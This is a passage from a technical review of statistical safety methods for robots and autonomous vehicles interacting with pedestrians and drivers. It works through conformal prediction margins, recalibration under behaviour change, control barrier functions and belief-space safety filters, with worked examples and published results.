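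r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ·r_j) / (1 + κ).

Suppose the current margin is 2 metres, the new data support 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.25. The next margin is (0.8 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.04 metres. This includes 0.24 metres to allow for people's reaction to the new plan. If κ were 0.6, the next margin would be 1.25 metres.

#### How much data each episode needs

For the stronger guarantee, the method replaces α with a smaller value,

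ᾱ_j = α − √( ln(1/δ_j) / (2n_j) ),

where n_j is the number of rollouts. It then takes the error in position n_j(1 − ᾱ_j), rounded up. Since ᾱ_j has to be positive, n_j must be greater than ln(1/δ_j) / (2α²). For α = 0.05 and δ_j = 0.01, this is 4.605 / 0.005, or just over 921. Each episode therefore needs at least 922 rollouts, and with exactly 922 the margin equals the largest error observed.

This number is high mostly because of the formula. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) choose the position from exact binomial probabilities. With their method, 90 rollouts are enough for the same α and δ_j, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01.

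The confidence also applies to each episode separately. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use δ_j = 0.05 in their experiments, so over 20 updates, the chance that at least one margin is too small could reach 64% if the updates fail independently.

A simulator can easily produce a thousand rollouts, but collecting them on a road would require a thousand encounters with the same starting position and the same robot plan. In the pedestrian study, this plan is a fixed sequence of controls. The person reacts to the car during the encounter, but the car adapts only between episodes. The guarantee therefore covers how people react to a fixed plan, but not how they interact with a robot that replans after every step.

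#### The need for a safe first plan

The method must start from a margin already known to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough to be valid for any plan. For a merging car, the obvious first plan is to wait.

But a robot that never tries to merge in front of drivers learns little about how they respond to merges. The inequality correctly accounts for this by adding a large allowance when the plan changes a lot. Suppose merging changes the robot's speed by 5 m/s at some step, and K_H is 2 metres for each metre per second. The allowance is then 10 metres, which may leave no gap long enough to merge into. The robot stays safe but never learns to merge, unless the planner can reach a merge through a series of small changes, such as edging towards the lane.

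#### What the two case studies found

The pedestrian study used 1,000 rollouts per episode, α = 0.1 and a required distance of 0.8 metres. With the allowance, the margin shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 metres, and the cost of the car's plan fell. The share of pedestrians who stayed within the margin and the share of safe encounters both remained on target throughout.

In the other study, one simulated quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 rollouts per episode. Its margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and 1.02 after five. Its reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. However, all four methods were safe in every run, including those with no allowance for a change in behaviour. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions with partners that did the same, so they reacted little when its margin changed. This study shows that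 the method can reduce an overcautious margin, but not that the allowance prevents collisions.

It also used κ = 0.6, although the proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3. The safety guarantee doesn't need that condition, and the proof's bounds are tighter as long as the margin only shrinks. In that case, with κ = 0.6, the bounds imply that each update cuts the distance to the final margin by at least a quarter, apart from sampling error. The results are consistent with this.

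### A driver who switches from yielding to going

Interaction-aware planners assume that the driver maximises reward. A tiny change in the robot's plan can then reverse her choice, which is hard to reconcile with the Lipschitz assumption.

Suppose yielding is always worth 1.00 to her, and holding her speed is worth 1.00 + 0.05 × (15 − v), where v is the robot's speed in metres per second as it merges. If the robot merges at 15.1 m/s, holding her speed is worth 0.995, so she yields. At 14.9 m/s it is worth 1.005, so she holds her speed. If yielding means braking at 2 m/s², her position after three seconds differs by 9 metres between the two cases, so K_H must be at least 9 / 0.2 = 45. Comparing 15.001 with 14.999 m/s raises this minimum to 4,500, and comparing still closer speeds on either side of 15 m/s raises it without limit. No finite K_H exists for this driver, so the lemma doesn't apply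 to her.

A robot's plan can also change abruptly. As the margin shrinks, a merge that was too tight suddenly fits, and the robot switches from waiting to merging. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive K_R for convex planning problems, in which any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Planning around a pedestrian may not be convex, because passing in front and passing behind can both be acceptable when a path halfway between them is not. Trying different margins one at a time doesn't require K_R, but it still requires K_H.

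Even where K_H exists, its formula can give a value too large to be useful. In the five-second pedestrian simulation, it gives about 190 if the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart. A change of 0.1 m/s in the car's plan would then require an allowance of 19 metres, although the simulated pedestrian's reaction can't carry them more than 5 metres off course in that time. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recognise that the formula can be far too cautious and suggest estimating the constants from simulations at a range of margins. But if every tested plan makes the driver yield, the estimate will be small even if the next plan would make her go.

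A bound on the fraction of such drivers who change their decision would work better. If their switching speeds are spread evenly between 14 and 16 m/s, changing the robot's speed by 0.02 m/s changes the decision of 1% of them. If the others behave as before, the chance of exceeding the old margin rises by at most one percentage point, however far that 1% move. This bound could preserve a guarantee even when individuals behave discontinuously, but it requires evidence about how the switching speeds are distributed.

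### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly, but without an allowance for the next change in behaviour. They look for a margin that stays the same when it is recalculated from data on how people respond to a robot using it. At that point the calibration data represent what will happen next, so the ordinary conformal guarantee applies.

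The process provably converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than one: how much the margin changes when behaviour changes, and how much behaviour changes when the margin does. The guarantee covers only the final margin. The method starts with no margin, and in the paper's two-vehicle simulation a controller without one collided in 43% of runs, a rate that is acceptable in a simulator but would not be on a road.

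In these tests, each vehicle planned its own route around the others:

| | Collisions | Positions outside the margin | Reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated and predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
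| Three vehicles, recalibrated | 1% | 11% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated and predictor retrained | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

The target was for at most 15% of positions to fall outside the margin with two vehicles, and at most 10% with three. Calibrating once gave a needlessly wide margin in one case and a far too narrow one in the other, so an engineer can't assume that ignoring people's reactions will make the margin wide enough. With three vehicles, the margin seemed to settle after four rounds, but it began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds without retraining the predictor.

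Cherenson and Panagou extend the approach of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues to teams of cooperating robots. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors aren't independent. The method therefore reduces each mission to a single score for each type of robot. If a mission with five robots succeeds when at least four stay within their error limits, the score is the second-largest of the five errors. A robot in a crowd needs the same precaution, because five pedestrians who step aside together provide only one observation of how people react.

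### Setting the margin on the safety condition

A prediction error matters only if it makes the robot's action unsafe. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate the error in a safety condition instead of the error in predicted position.

The condition comes from a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is at least zero when the state is safe. Gonzales and colleagues use

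h = d² − 1,

where d is the distance in metres between the robot and a person. The robot must choose actions for which the rate of change of h, plus h itself, is at least zero. The robot may therefore approach someone, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. At 2 metres, h is 3 and the gap may close at up to 0.75 m/s. At 1.1 metres, h is 0.21 and the gap may close at less than 0.1 m/s. The full method subtracts a further allowance because the robot can change its controls only at fixed intervals.

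How fast the gap closes also depends on the person, so the robot has to predict her action to evaluate the condition. The robot then requires the predicted value to be at least λ instead of zero. Conformal risk control, a variant of conformal prediction, sets λ to limit an average loss. The loss is the amount by which the error in the predicted value exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't. The method gives recent data more weight and keeps the average loss to at most a + s, where the engineer chooses a, and s allows for the data not being exchangeable.

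Their theorem turns this average into a probability. If the current state is safe and the robot requires the predicted value to be at least

λ + (a + s) / p,

then the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − p. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative and averages a + s exceeds (a + s)/p with probability at most p.

With a = p = 0.01 and s = 0, the extra term is 1. When the robot and the person are both still, this raises the minimum distance from 1 metre to about 1.4 metres, even if λ is zero. If s were 0.02, the term would be 3 and the minimum distance would be 2 metres. Gonzales and colleagues concede that s is hard to compute, but they expect it to be small when behaviour changes gradually.

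#### One safe step and eighty safe steps

The theorem covers a single step, but the head-on encounters in the experiments last 80 steps of 0.1 seconds. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 80 are safe with probability 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Without independence, the theorem guarantees only that this probability is at least 20%.

To be sure of 99% over the whole encounter, the robot would need p = 0.01/80 = 0.000125. With a still at 0.01, the extra term grows from 1 to 80, and a stationary robot would have to stay 9 metres from a stationary person. The engineer could choose a smaller a, but the weights limit how small it can be. If each observation has 99% of the weight of the one after it, and the loss can be as large as 1, then a can't go below 0.01 however much data she collects. Weighting the data more evenly removes this limit but makes the method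 slower to adapt when behaviour changes.

#### Results with simulated people

Gonzales and colleagues ran 100 head-on encounters with one person and 500 runs among several people. They compared a filter without a margin, one with a fixed margin, and one in which a neural network adjusted λ to the situation.

| | Collisions | Safety violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no margin | 16% | 57% | 100% |
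| One person, fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| One person, adjusted margin | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Several people, no margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Several people, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49% | 31.6% |
| Several people, adjusted margin | 3% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin is the best compromise, but the robot didn't exactly meet its 99% target, which Gonzales and colleagues attribute to errors in the neural network. The theorem assumes a correctly calibrated λ, but the network only estimates it. The algorithm as printed also applies λ without the extra term that the theorem requires.

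The 15% violation rate may be consistent with a per-step guarantee. If it counts encounters with at least one violation, it corresponds to about 0.2% per step, which is below the 1% that a filter with a 99% per-step guarantee allows.

The human model is the main weakness for a merging car. In the runs with several people, the model is built from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, so it can't have learned how people respond to one. Gonzales and colleagues also calibrate λ while a different controller drives the robot, and they acknowledge that both versions of their filter would perform worse if behaviour changed after deployment.

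### Filters that track what the robot believes

Unlike the filter of Tian and colleagues, a belief-space safety filter includes the robot's beliefs in the state, so it can account for how they will change. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) develops a way to certify such a filter.

In Hu's example, an autonomous vehicle meets someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road, and a rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. The vehicle also tracks nine possible destinations for the person. It updates the probability of each possibility as it observes the person's movement. If the probability that the person is a rider falls below 0.2, the filter stops guarding against actions that only a rider could take.

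The filter solves the same kind of worst-case game as a reachability tube, but this game has 18 variables, so a neural network approximates the solution. Seven variables describe physical positions and motion, and eleven describe the robot's beliefs.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the robot faced an opponent that had learned to cause failures, partly by moving in ways that kept the robot uncertain. The belief-space filter kept 94.3% of trials safe, and the robot completed the task in 99.8%. A filter that ignored beliefs kept 77.7% safe, and the robot completed the task in 37.6%.

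#### The inference hypothesis

An exact belief-space filter is safe against any opponent if the inference hypothesis holds. This hypothesis says that, at every moment, the robot gives enough probability to at least one type of person who could take the action the person actually takes. Equivalently, the person's action always lies within the range of actions the filter guards against. If the robot gives "rider" a probability of 0.15 and the person then sets off at 8 m/s, the hypothesis fails. The robot doesn't have to identify the person's type correctly, but it must not rule out the relevant type too early.

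The hypothesis can fail when the robot learns too slowly or the designers chose the wrong limits for a type. The neural network also makes errors. Hu therefore tests the complete system and derives a statistical bound from the number of failures.

#### Certifying only where the inference is reliable

Hu first sampled 20,000 starting states from the region the network classed as safe and simulated 10 seconds from each. In 438 runs, the vehicle hit the person or left the road. The certified failure rate is the rate at which 20,000 runs would have only a 10⁻⁵ probability of producing 438 or fewer failures. This probability, called the confidence parameter, is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the certificate too optimistic.

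The inference hypothesis failed in 475 of the runs, and 338 of those were unsafe. In the remaining 19,525 runs, only 100 were unsafe. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold throughout the run. He then repeated the test using only starting states that the classifier accepted:

| | All states classed as safe | States where inference is trusted |
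|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs out of 20,000 | 438 | 107 |
| Observed safety rate | 97.81% | 99.47% |
| Certified safety rate | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Being more cautious everywhere helped less. When Hu kept all the states but raised the network's threshold for calling a state safe from 0.1 to 0.7, the certified rate rose only to 98.7%.

Of the 107 remaining failures, 101 involved wrong inference and 6 occurred when the inference was right, down from 100 before. The classifier therefore seems to have excluded both states where the inference was likely to fail and some that were dangerous for other reasons.

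The classifier rejected 4.67% of the random starting states in a test set, and the certificate doesn't cover those states. For them, Hu proposes that the vehicle return control to a human driver or use a more conservative filter with its own certificate. The overall failure rate depends on how well this backup works. If it failed in 30% of rejected states, the overall rate could be about 2.2%, roughly what Hu observed before excluding any states.

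The certified rate is also an average over the starting states Hu sampled. If failures cluster in situations that are common on real roads, the vehicle will fail more often than certified.

#### One simulated opponent

The certificate holds for one fixed simulated opponent. Hu argues that because this opponent tries to cause failures, less aggressive people should usually be no more dangerous. This is plausible but unproven. The opponent only approximates the worst case, and an ordinary pedestrian who hesitates halfway across might cause an inference error that the opponent never triggered.

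Hu also assumes that applying the filter leaves the distribution of encounters unchanged. The filter was running during the simulated test, so the results include this opponent's reactions to it. Real people may react differently, and their behaviour may change as they get used to the vehicle. For example, more pedestrians may step out in front of it if they learn that it always stops. Hu recognises that the assumption may fail when the filter strongly influences people, and suggests extending the work with methods that account for shifts in the distribution.
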